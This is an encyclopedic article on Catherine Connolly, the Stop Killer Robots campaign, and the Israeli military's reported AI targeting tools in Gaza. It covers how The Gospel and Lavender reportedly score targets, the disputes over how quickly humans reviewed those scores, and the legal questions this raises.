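# Catherine Connolly on AI targeting systems reported in Gaza

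## Connolly, her research team and the tools reported in Gaza

Catherine Connolly is a researcher in international law and security. When the war in Gaza began, she managed Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The campaign wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets from sensor data without further human action. The war followed the attack by Palestinian armed groups on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Within months, journalists reported that the Israeli military was using AI to help choose its targets. Two programs drew most of the attention. The Gospel lists buildings to attack, and Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A third, "Where's Daddy?", tracks a chosen person to a place where a strike can reach them. None of these programs fires a weapon,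 so they fit awkwardly within a campaign about weapons that strike targets themselves.

### The researcher and the campaign

Connolly, who is not the President of Ireland of the same name, holds a doctorate from Dublin City University and a master's degree in war studies from King's College London. She researched and lectured in Dublin before joining Stop Killer Robots in 2021, according to an older edition of the campaign's *About Us*. She is no longer on the staff list. The campaign's *Our team*, which dates from August 2025 or later, lists two researchers and no manager for Automated Decision Research. The newest edition of *About Us* has no entry for the research team. The lists give no leaving date or later post for Connolly.

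The campaign is a coalition of more than 300 non-governmental organisations, formed in October 2012. Its steering committee includes Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign until 2021, and Amnesty International. Both have published on the Israeli tools, but because they belong to the campaign, their work is not outside confirmation of its arguments.

Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring team, tracks which states support a binding treaty, studies automated decision-making in war and in wider society, and monitors weapons that already exist or that makers have announced, according to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* reports that the team had profiled the positions of 173 states and the features of 25 weapons systems by the end of that year. The team warned that some of these systems were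 not autonomous weapons but included them because they pointed to a trend. It later treated the Gaza tools in much the same way.

### What they have put on record about Gaza

Connolly's own statements, her team's publications and the campaign's unsigned statements are separate records, and hers is the shortest. The clearest remark on Gaza under her own name is one sentence from 2024. Her team also commented to the press on Israel's development of military AI, so she may have said more.

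Her best-known work on the theme came before the war. In December 2022 the campaign launched her explainer on "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. SGI, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the coalition, reported that she also gave the first video interview in the series. DailyAI's undated article *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* quotes her warning that "just a software change" could make semi-autonomous robotic systems fully autonomous. She mentions neither The Gospel nor Lavender in that remark. Her warning concerns weapons that still have a person in the loop, and it does not fully apply to software that draws up target lists.

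After the war began, Stop Killer Robots responded to the news about The Gospel with an unsigned, undated statement, *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza*. The campaign conceded that the system was not an autonomous weapon, but objected that operators might come to rely on its recommendations and act on them without understanding how the software produced them.

In its year-end summary at the end of December 2023, the research team said it knew of no verified report that Israel had used autonomous weapons in Gaza, and it classed The Gospel as a decision-support system. It also noted that Israel had requested Switchblade loitering munitions, small drones that circle an area before diving onto a target, and that a human still had to confirm their targets.

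Another Stop Killer Robots statement, *Use of robots for military purposes in Gaza*, dealt with remote-controlled robot "dogs" that Israel reportedly used for surveillance. The campaign acknowledged that the robots did not appear to carry weapons. The statement is undated, but it mentions one earlier targeting tool and not Lavender, which suggests that the campaign wrote it before April 2024. After the Lavender story broke that month, the campaign published *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, the most detailed of the unsigned texts. It criticised the scoring of Gaza's population and the reported lack of checks on the results.

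That same spring, Connolly (2024), in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cited "Israel's use of AI target recommendation systems in Gaza" alongside munitions with image recognition in Ukraine. She did not name any system. She wrote that such reports raised significant concerns about respect for international law and the protection of civilians. She added that there was not yet a verified report of a weapon that both chose and attacked a target without human approval, though several states were developing and deploying "precursor systems".

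Automated Decision Research also contributed to the background research for "Stop Killer AI", an interactive web story about Lavender by Visualizing Palestine, an organisation that presents research on Palestinian life in graphic form. Stop Killer Robots disclosed this in *Visualizing Palestine's "Killer AI" story and the power of digital storytelling*, an interview with the developer Nate Wright. The interview is undated, but Wright's remark that almost a year had passed since the early months of the war suggests it took place in late 2024 or soon after. The campaign did not specify which research the team supplied, so the story's claims remain Visualizing Palestine's own.

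The later entries all come from the campaign. It issued a statement on the resumption of Israeli airstrikes on 18 March 2025. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) dates a coalition's joint statement on AI in military targeting to June 2026. Spill's *Rights groups call for a halt of AI tech use* includes the campaign among more than a hundred signatories. In the text published by Amnesty International USA, the signatories named Lavender, The Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" and argued that such systems may hide international crimes behind "a veneer of perceived algorithmic objectivity".

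### What each tool reportedly does

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes The Gospel, "Habsora" in Hebrew, as a system that produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack. It predates the war, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) traced one of the earliest mentions of it to an innovation award in 2020. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, explained there that other AI programs first gather and classify the intelligence, and that The Gospel comes last. The Israeli military has spoken publicly of the system and its "rapid and automatic extraction of updated intelligence".

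Lavender rates people in Gaza for their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups, and the military can then label those with high ratings as targets. Its inputs include covert surveillance images and open-source intelligence, according to The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025).

Human Rights Watch writes that the "Where's Daddy?" tool "purports to determine" when a target is in a particular location. That location was often the family home. Fortune (2024), summarising the first press investigation of Lavender, reported that the military tended to bomb its targets at home and relied on automated systems to tell when they had arrived.

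### From data to strike

The published accounts, joined together, give roughly this sequence for a strike:

1. Israeli surveillance of Gaza supplies data, and AI programs sort and classify it.
2. The Gospel proposes a building, or Lavender gives a person a high score.
3. An intelligence analyst vets the recommendation, and a senior officer enters it in the "target bank", the military's store of approved targets.
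4. If the target is a person, "Where's Daddy?" signals that they have reached a particular place.
5. Planners match the target with a munition, an aircraft and a time.
6. Forces carry out the strike, usually from the air.

Some of these steps are better supported by evidence than others. The planning step may involve another AI model, Fire Factory, which calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. But Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* described that model in July 2023, before the war, so its role in the later strikes is an inference. The account of the vetting step is contested. It comes from an Israeli intelligence official who spoke anonymously to the *Washington Post*, in a report that Slashdot excerpted. Other Israeli sources described how officers handled Lavender's output very differently.

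### How this is known, and what the military replies

Those other sources spoke to *+972 Magazine*, an independent outlet run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, which published the reports with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The report on The Gospel appeared in late 2023 and the one on Lavender in April 2024. Both relied on unnamed people inside Israeli intelligence. Lucy Suchman, writing for the AI Now Institute, singled out the report on The Gospel for its insider testimony, which linked the software to looser rules on what the military could bomb and how many civilians it could expect to kill.

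Insiders can describe practices that no official would announce, but readers cannot question these sources, and nobody outside the military can inspect the software. *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, calls the accounts "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value. That caveat matters most for claims about conduct, such as how carefully officers checked a name. The tools' basic purpose is better supported, because the *Washington Post* later described both The Gospel and Lavender in similar terms and had an Israeli official among its sources.

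The military generally responds that the software assists people who make the decisions. The official told the *Post* that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the "big data processing" systems, and that The Gospel and the other AI tools do not make decisions autonomously. In a statement to the newspaper, also quoted by Slashdot, the military argued that the tools had if anything "minimized collateral damage" and made a "human-led process" more accurate.

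Both this reply and the *+972* reports describe software that recommends targets and a person who approves them, but they disagree about what that approval involves. A rule requiring an officer's signature cannot settle the disagreement, since an officer can sign after studying a recommendation for an hour or only glancing at it.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and human control

As the military describes them, the tools are what specialists call AI decision support systems. These systems analyse data and make recommendations, in this case about targets, to a person who decides. In an Asser Institute interview about such systems, a doctoral researcher gave Lavender and The Gospel as examples.

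Connolly's article uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons. After a person activates such a weapon, the weapon itself triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", the set of data features used to identify a person or object as a target. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, and may not know them.

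The Gaza tools fall outside the category by that test. Lavender assigns a score to a named person, and someone must still decide to attack that person and send an aircraft. "Where's Daddy?" comes closest to qualifying, because data about a person's whereabouts determines when the attack happens, but the published accounts describe it as locating people, not releasing weapons.

The campaign accepts that these tools are not killer robots. In its Lavender statement, it called the program a data processing system, "not an autonomous weapon", and wrote that a human separately makes and carries out the decision to strike. It had earlier said the same of The Gospel.

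In the same statement, however, the campaign complained of a "lack of meaningful human control" over the attacks. To hold both views, it has to distinguish a human decision from human control. Meaningful human control requires people to understand, judge and be able to stop each use of force, not merely approve it. Connolly breaks this standard down into working rules that require users to be able to understand how a system functions and predict what an attack will do in the setting where they use it. The rules also limit how long the system runs, over what area and at what scale. She warns that without such rules, control becomes a "box-ticking" exercise.

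She wrote those rules for weapons that act on their own after launch, and they only partly fit a program that recommends targets. A limit on how long a weapon may search for targets has no obvious equivalent in software that ranks names in an office. The requirement that users understand the system applies more easily. An officer who doesn't know why the software recommended a name can formally approve it, but has no independent grounds for thinking the decision is right.

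## How people are turned into data and scored as targets

Connolly made her fullest argument about treating people as data almost a year before the war, in a short explainer called *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022). The explainer is about autonomous weapons, but the campaign later applied its central idea to Lavender.

### The argument of the 2022 explainer

Connolly places autonomous weapons at the far end of a range of automated decisions. An algorithm that sets students' grades may treat some of them unfairly. A bank's software may combine a person's address and debts with their race, gender or age and refuse them a loan. Facial recognition may lead police to arrest the wrong person. In her view, turning information about people into digital form becomes a problem when the information feeds a decision that harms them. With a weapon, the harm is injury or death.

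The sensors on such a weapon register properties such as weight, heat or movement. A match with its target profile triggers the strike, without anyone looking at the person in its path and deciding whether to attack. In Connolly's words, that person is "'sensed' by the machine as a collection of data points".

She concludes that giving machines this power "undermines human dignity", because they process people as objects. Her objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes, since a weapon that struck only enemy fighters would still kill each of them because some readings matched a profile. Stop Killer Robots' later briefing, *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*, likewise calls digital dehumanisation "inherent" in autonomous weapons that target humans.

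In the explainer, Connolly also warns of error, writing that machines cannot doubt themselves or judge the complicated scenes that arise in war. She asks what existing data a target profile is based on, and how a user can know who falls within it. These profiles can be biased. The legal scholar Emelie Andersin gives an example in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), in which a prejudiced developer trains a model mostly on images of one ethnic group, and the model learns to label members of that group as lawful targets far more often than others.

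In its statement on Lavender, Stop Killer Robots wrote that ranking Gaza's general population by behavioural profile "reduces human beings to data points". This partly parallels the explainer, because Lavender has something like a target profile, though it draws on surveillance records rather than a weapon's sensors. Connolly's complaint that no person takes part in the decision does not apply to Lavender, since the campaign accepts that a human decides whether to strike.

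### From surveillance records to a score

Abraham (2024) wrote in *‘Lavender’*, the *+972* report that revealed the program of that name, that the military had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The best clue to the method is a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or one with the same underlying technology.

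The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. The algorithm finds characteristics that these people share in the surveillance data, then looks for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. The rest are "unlabelled", meaning that nobody has established which of them are fighters and which are civilians.

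Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a large population. This criticism is too harsh for the technique in general, which can work well if the starting group is typical of all fighters. But without confirmed civilians to test it on, developers will struggle to measure how often it marks a civilian. Andersin cites a 2021 assessment of that year's Gaza conflict, which found that the Israeli military lacked data to teach its algorithms what is not a target. In a shorter post for the Lieber Institute, she describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning, in which developers label the training examples in advance, so even the basic method is uncertain.

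Sources agree more about which features raise a score. Three people familiar with the systems told the *Washington Post* that these included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently switching addresses and phone numbers, and appearing by name in Hamas files. Human Rights Watch points out that a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine" and some of the same features.

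None of these features is an act of fighting, and some are things people do to survive a war. On 13 October 2023 the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. A change of address might have suggested in 2021 that someone was a militant, but by the end of 2023 it could apply to almost anyone. It is unclear whether the developers adjusted for this.

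Lavender's ratings run from 1 to 100, and officers set the threshold above which they can mark someone as a target. If they lower the threshold, they can mark more fighters but also more civilians.

The military also reportedly changed "the bar of what a Hamas operative is", separately from the threshold for how closely a person must resemble one. This definition determines who counts as an operative, and so what the algorithm learns to look for. According to Abraham's sources, as Andersin relays them, the training data included non-military employees of the Hamas government. Lavender wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had the same name as a militant.

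Other mistakes arose because the military identified people by their phones. An intelligence officer quoted by Common Dreams said that a suspect might give his phone to his son, an older brother or "just a random man", and that the military would then bomb that person at home with his family. He said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way. Even if the rating of the phone's original owner was correct, the strike would kill someone else.

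The best-known figure, 37,000, is the number of people the program marked, not the number Israel attacked or killed. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reported that the database listed that many potential targets "at one stage", while Andersin writes of at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks. Officers could move the threshold, so the total probably reflects the setting used at a particular time.

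### What "90% accurate" means

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, about two weeks into the war. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. Ynet, an Israeli news site, also reported that approval followed a check of a random sample.

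If the sample fairly represented the whole list, one in ten of the people marked did not belong on it, or 3,700 of 37,000 (this reference's own arithmetic, though Andersin arrives at the same number). Andersin describes them as unlawfully targeted, on the stated assumption that Israel attacked everyone on the list, which the reports do not establish. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error means the true error rate could plausibly be between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

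"90% accurate" could also mean that the program gives the right answer for 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians. That would be far worse, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. The table shows the result for an invented population of one million adults, including 30,000 fighters. The arithmetic is again this reference's own.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
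| Civilians | 97,000 | 873,000 | 970,000 |
| Everyone | 124,000 | 876,000 | 1,000,000 |

The program classifies 90% of the population correctly, but only 27,000 of the 124,000 people it marks (22%) are fighters. An officer told that the program is "90% accurate" would be badly wrong to assume that 90% of the people it marks are fighters.

The reported check fits the more favourable meaning, because the personnel examined people whom Lavender had already marked. But the figure applies only to the threshold and definition in use when they drew the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold, the names this added would have had lower scores, and more of them would probably have been civilians. The personnel also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A police officer on its payroll could count as a correct result and still be a civilian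 under the law of war.

Errors can also occur before scoring begins. Two former senior military leaders told the *Post* that an internal audit had found that some of the military's AI systems for Arabic misunderstood key slang words and phrases. The newspaper also reported that one audit of a language-processing technology found it less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these coded conversations from ones about fruit. The *Post* does not describe these findings as a test of Lavender, so they cannot be added to its 10% error rate. But if misread conversations fed into the scores, they could have made ordinary contacts look suspicious.

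### When a person's status is in doubt

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from people they may lawfully attack. Israel has only partially ratified the relevant treaties, but Andersin notes that this requirement is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and so are civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) writes that its procedures use these two categories. If a person's status is in doubt, attackers must treat them as a civilian.

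The campaign argued that ranking the population with a 10% margin of error "raises grave concerns" about compliance with this law. A score is a probability, so it nearly always leaves some doubt, as does most intelligence. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't require certainty. An analyst who uses scores to decide which files to open can still meet that duty.

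The conflict begins when the threshold replaces verification. Someone who scores just above the threshold then loses civilian protection because of a setting that officers can change. The average error rate doesn't resolve the doubt either, since the rule protects each person separately. Even on a list that is 90% accurate, the evidence for some names will be much weaker than for others. Ben Daniel argued in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (*+972*, 2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

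Human Rights Watch compares Lavender with predictive policing, which treats people as suspects before they have done anything. It argues that such scoring in war creates a presumption that people are targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. It finds that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on the recommendations without sufficient scrutiny or additional information and the attacks harmed civilians. The German outlet netzpolitik.org went further in its introduction to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, saying that an analysis of Lavender shows that the system violates humanitarian law.

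Andersin adds that an algorithm can find correlations but cannot establish causes, and that direct participation in hostilities depends on context and intention. This objection is stronger when the question is whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at a given moment, because a person's contacts reveal very little about that. Contacts are relevant evidence of membership in an armed group, though far from proof.

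The campaign's legal concern is therefore well founded where officers acted on a score without verifying it, but it does not show that scoring itself is unlawful. Whether the concern applies to Gaza depends on how officers handled the names.

### The military's reply and the comparison with human analysts

The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts cannot rely solely on a person's inclusion in it to identify a target. This is compatible with much of the press reporting, which described a list of scored suspects. The dispute is over whether officers treated those suspects as confirmed operatives.

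In its reply to the *Guardian*, however, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. Even if the tool presented was not Lavender, it used machine learning to find suspected militants.

The military also argues that it needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026), an opinion piece in Israel National News, called Lavender an "inevitable appurtenance" of the conflict. That need may justify using software to sort the data, but it doesn't make the scores more reliable.

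A better defence is that human analysts also make mistakes and profile people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that militaries use AI to sort raw data partly to avoid errors caused by fatigue. One Israeli soldier, quoted in the London Review of Books, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism". As evidence of human bias, Andersin cites a 2009 study in which US cadets decided to shoot more quickly when they saw images of men in traditional Middle Eastern clothing.

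This defence lacks a comparison, because the reported check of Lavender gives no error rate for analysts who worked on the same cases without it. In the audit of the language software, the human officer did better than the software, though on a different task. A flaw in the algorithm also affects more people than one analyst's prejudice does, because it applies to everyone the algorithm scores rather than only to that analyst's files.

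### Dignity and accuracy

Better engineering could in principle address the objections about accuracy. Developers could add confirmed civilians to the training data, officers could raise the threshold, and the military could publish its error rates and how it measured them. These changes would not address Connolly's objection about dignity, which would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. That objection also underlies the campaign's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

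But the dignity objection is harder to apply to Lavender than to an autonomous weapon. In a version quoted by Kahn (2022), the philosopher Peter Asaro objects to "an automated system making the decision to take a human life". By the campaign's own account, Lavender does not make that decision. A defender could add that an analyst's file also reduces a person to addresses, contacts and intercepted calls, so if that alone offends dignity, much ordinary intelligence work does too.

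The campaign's best answer is its point about ranking the general population. An analyst usually opens a file on someone who has already drawn attention, but Lavender reportedly scores people nobody had reason to suspect, and so treats each of them as a possible target from the start. Human Rights Watch makes a different argument, that sorting people as data may make it easier to decide to harm them, which evidence about officers' behavior could confirm or refute. Connolly's claim is moral, and in Lavender's case its force depends on whether anyone considered the person behind the score before approving the strike.

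## Human approval, speed and civilian harm

The Stop Killer Robots campaign accepts that a person approves each Israeli strike, but argues that approval without understanding does not amount to control. Connolly's one clear sentence on Gaza does not discuss how officers approved targets, so this part of the argument comes from the campaign's unsigned statements. After the Lavender story broke, the campaign criticised the reported "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt the program's lists without having to check why a name was included or look at the raw intelligence.

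The Stop Killer Robots campaign has made the same point about the US military. Its *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems* discusses Project Convergence, an exercise whose participants boasted that they could detect and fire on a target within 20 seconds. The campaign asked whether an operator could make a sound decision in that time or was just "hitting an 'I-believe button'". The worry goes back at least to 2016, when Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of the non-profit Article 36 cautioned against relying on a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button", according to The Economist's *Israel's use of AI in Gaza is coming under closer scrutiny*.

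### Automation bias and the 20-second review

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Human Rights Watch attributes it partly to a belief that digital tools are more neutral than people, and cites studies in which people kept relying on automated output even when other information contradicted it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that militaries may rely too heavily on such systems. The risk grows when officers are under pressure to find many targets quickly.

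The bias is dangerous here because the officer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses "detection rate" to mean the rate at which a human operator spots wrongly marked civilians. Suppose ten names in a hundred are wrong. An officer who catches half of them leaves five civilians on the list, and one who trusts the software completely leaves all ten.

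According to Wolf, an operator can catch a mistake by looking at some of the underlying data and asking whether the result seems plausible, or by checking something the software did not take into account. The *+972* report says officers made a single check of the second kind, which was that the target was male, because they knew of no female operatives. This would catch the mistake if Lavender had wrongly marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name.

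One of the six intelligence officers who spoke to *+972* gave the best-known figure for the time spent. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target", the officer said, in a passage reproduced by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University project. The National also reported a 20-second review, but for what the military calls a "time constrained target". That review may be a last check before an urgent strike rather than the approval of names on a list, so it only weakly supports the officer's account.

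At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 working hours (this reference's own arithmetic). Ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in under three days, compared with about 231 days if they spent half an hour on each name. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate, so it does not show that anyone reviewed the whole list at this speed. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a name that a colleague had already researched in depth, but the *+972* sources said that the army did not require that research.

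### The military's verification rules

The IDF describes a much stricter process in a statement last updated in October 2026. A trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. When The Gospel suggests a building, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion and consult other sources where relevant. The same procedure prohibits relying solely on Lavender's database. A commander who did not identify the target then considers legal, operational and humanitarian advice and decides whether to strike.

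The military had earlier described its goal as a "complete match" between The Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. This would be a strong safeguard if the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing the software's answer, but an analyst who sees that answer first may find reasons to agree with it. Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI piece, noted that the military had not explained what happens when the two recommendations differ.

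The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan defend the process. They call the tools' contribution "very preliminary" and say that senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the recommendations afterwards. Mimran adds that lawyers and commanders sometimes send targets back. The rejection rate would help in judging the quality of the review, but the military's statement gives neither that rate nor a minimum time for checking a name.

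The military calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. Neither denial addresses how long officers spent reviewing each name. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott wrote that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second review in its earlier replies. The published rules and the officer's account can therefore both be true, although the military's silence is not an admission.

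### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview before the war that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of May 2021, he said, its new "machine" produced 100 a day, and forces attacked half of them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report exposes the role of AI in Israel's targeting of civilians* quotes him. At 100 a day, 11 days would yield 1,100 targets, which would have taken 22 years at the old rate (this reference's own arithmetic).

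That rise was not due to software alone. Kochavi was comparing a war with years that were mostly quieter, and he was describing a whole target division with hundreds of officers and soldiers. According to Sylvia, Israel announced the division in 2019 because the air force had run out of known targets after a few weeks in earlier conflicts. Still, Israeli officers have said publicly that the digital tools let them generate a year's worth of targets within days.

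The pace was faster still in the war that began in October 2023. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB. The military said it used AI to select many of these targets but has not published how many.

More recommendations leave less time to review each one unless the military also adds reviewers. Working from Mimran's figure of at most 50 lawyers on rotation, Elliott guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting decisions at any one time in the first week. If all ten worked without a break, each target would get about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time (this reference's own calculation). However, some of the targets were probably known Hamas sites that analysts had examined before the war.

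Brian Cox, an academic and former military lawyer, disputed Elliott's reasoning in the comments below the article. He wrote that a lawyer does not have to review every file, because commanders and their staff learn to apply the law themselves, and that urgent strikes call for a shorter assessment. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so few targets other than rocket launchers can have been urgent. Cox is right that a strike is not unlawful just because no lawyer reviewed it. But Israel cites its legal reviews as evidence that its strikes are lawful, and that evidence is weaker if the lawyers had little time.

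Officers may also have felt pressure to fill the target list. One intelligence source, quoted in The Conversation, said, "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets." Sylvia, in his later article for RUSI, suggests that automation bias, such pressure and fatigue together led to the hurried reviews. If so, warning officers about automation bias would not be enough, since an officer who distrusts the software still has to get through the list.

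### Strikes on homes

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm how it works. The group warns that phone location data is not accurate enough to show that a specific person is in a specific place. Even when the alert is correct, the person's family is likely to be there too.

The law of war does not forbid attacking a fighter at home, but attackers must take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, including in their choice of weapon, time and place. Wolf observes that waiting for people to reach their homes would appear to maximise the harm to others. An attacker could defend the choice if forces could find the target only at home, but the military would have to show this for that particular strike.

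The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also applies, though this requires less than everything possible. As Wolf reads the rule, a commander weighs the civilian lives a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as a delay or the use of analysts' time. He argues that the duty covers every stage, from choosing the features that raise a score to confirming who is in the house.

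On this reading, the law sets no minimum review time, but it makes a 20-second review hard to defend when the target is a junior militant at home. A rocket crew may escape while an analyst checks the file. Checking a name on a list that officers will act on days later is less urgent, and ten more minutes would mostly use staff time. A higher error rate strengthens the case for a longer review.

### The reported civilian allowance

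*+972*'s sources also described fixed limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. RUSI gives the alleged limits as 15 to 20 for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. An Israeli commander could exceed the limit for a high-value target with a superior's approval. The US military used a similar limit, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", in Iraq and Afghanistan, but Sylvia writes that Western militaries tolerated far fewer deaths.

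The principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes that the law sets no number and that the principle is the same whatever technology the attacker uses. An allowance of 15 is therefore not unlawful in itself. A military can use it to decide which strikes need a more senior officer's approval, and still assess each strike below the limit. Cox stresses that the formal American method for estimating collateral damage has this purpose and does not replace the legal judgement. Officers breach the principle if they treat the allowance as permission and skip the assessment. The IDF says that its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike and rule out strikes by category, which directly contradicts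 the sources.

The allowance is an upper limit and does not predict the number of deaths. If Israel had killed 15 civilians for each of the 37,000 people on the list, the total would be 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population (this reference's own calculation). The real toll is far lower, so either most people on the list were not attacked in this way, or most strikes killed fewer civilians than the reported limit.

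Proportionality weighs civilian deaths against the value of killing a fighter. If the man in the house is not a fighter, there is no such value to weigh against the deaths. The reported 10% error rate therefore has to be considered together with the allowance for civilian deaths. A commander who accepts 15 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant also accepts some chance of killing 16 civilians and no militant.

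The estimate of expected deaths may be wrong as well. Human Rights Watch examined another Israeli tool, which used phone data to track the evacuation of northern Gaza on a map of 620 blocks. Officers told journalists that it helped them decide what they could do in an area and which weapons to use. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found related military data online, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. It warned that phones without power or a signal could make a full neighbourhood look empty. Sylvia, however, sees no reason to doubt Israel's casualty estimates, given the quality of its intelligence, which would mean that commanders knew roughly how many civilians they would kill.

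### What the casualty figures can show

Gaza's authorities had reported more than 45,000 deaths by 16 December 2024, according to GRIP (2025). Spill reported, without attribution, that more than 73,000 Palestinians had been killed by mid-2026, with thousands more missing or presumed dead under the rubble. Neither figure separates civilians from fighters.

No public data show how many of these deaths followed an AI recommendation, so the death toll cannot establish how much of the harm the software contributed to. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Brianna Rosen, in the Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, said there was "very little transparency" about the tools' use.

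### The tools or the commanders' rules?

Sylvia concludes that Israel used AI "to expand and expedite its target cycle" rather than to refine its targeting. He cites the number of targets, the reports of hurried reviews and the lack of any sign that the military learned from strikes that killed civilians. *+972* reported that the military had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, neither officers nor developers would find out when the software had marked the wrong person.

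He nevertheless blames failures of accuracy "solely on human choices". In his earlier article, he doubted that The Gospel could produce finished targets at all and argued that Israeli personnel knowingly approved every strike. He also wrote that military lawyers had to sign off on each target. After the Lavender reports, he changed his view of the software and thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, but he still held commanders responsible.

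Elliott tries to reconcile the Israeli military's account with that of the intelligence officers who spoke to the press. He thinks the military correctly describes the tools' purpose and how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened after 7 October. In his view, software meant to help analysts became a way to validate targets quickly, amid widespread anger and a defence minister's announcement that he was removing restraints. Cox calls this conjecture based on hearsay from people whose credibility nobody can test. He suggests instead that a military that cares about the law used technology to improve its targeting.

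Elliott's account fits more of the evidence because it explains how detailed rules and hurried approvals could coexist. Cox's objection does apply to Elliott's claim about revenge, because a high rate of strikes shows haste but does not by itself prove the motive.

Defenders of the tools also claim that they can protect civilians. The Japan Times' *Israel quietly embeds AI military systems* (2023) reports that, before the war, proponents argued such algorithms might surpass human abilities and help the military minimise casualties, and the IDF makes a similar claim for its own tools. This is possible. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why an AI-based system must mark more civilians by mistake than people would, and Sylvia suggests that planning software could quickly show how many people different bombs would kill, so that commanders could choose a smaller one or cancel the strike. But the benefit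 depends on how the military uses the time it saves. If it uses that time to find more targets, each one gets no more scrutiny than before.

A guided bomb is precise if it hits the point where the crew aimed it, but even an accurate strike on an apartment building can kill the neighbours. Sylvia notes that the 900-kilogram GBU-31, which Israel has used with a guidance kit, has a lethal radius of hundreds of metres.

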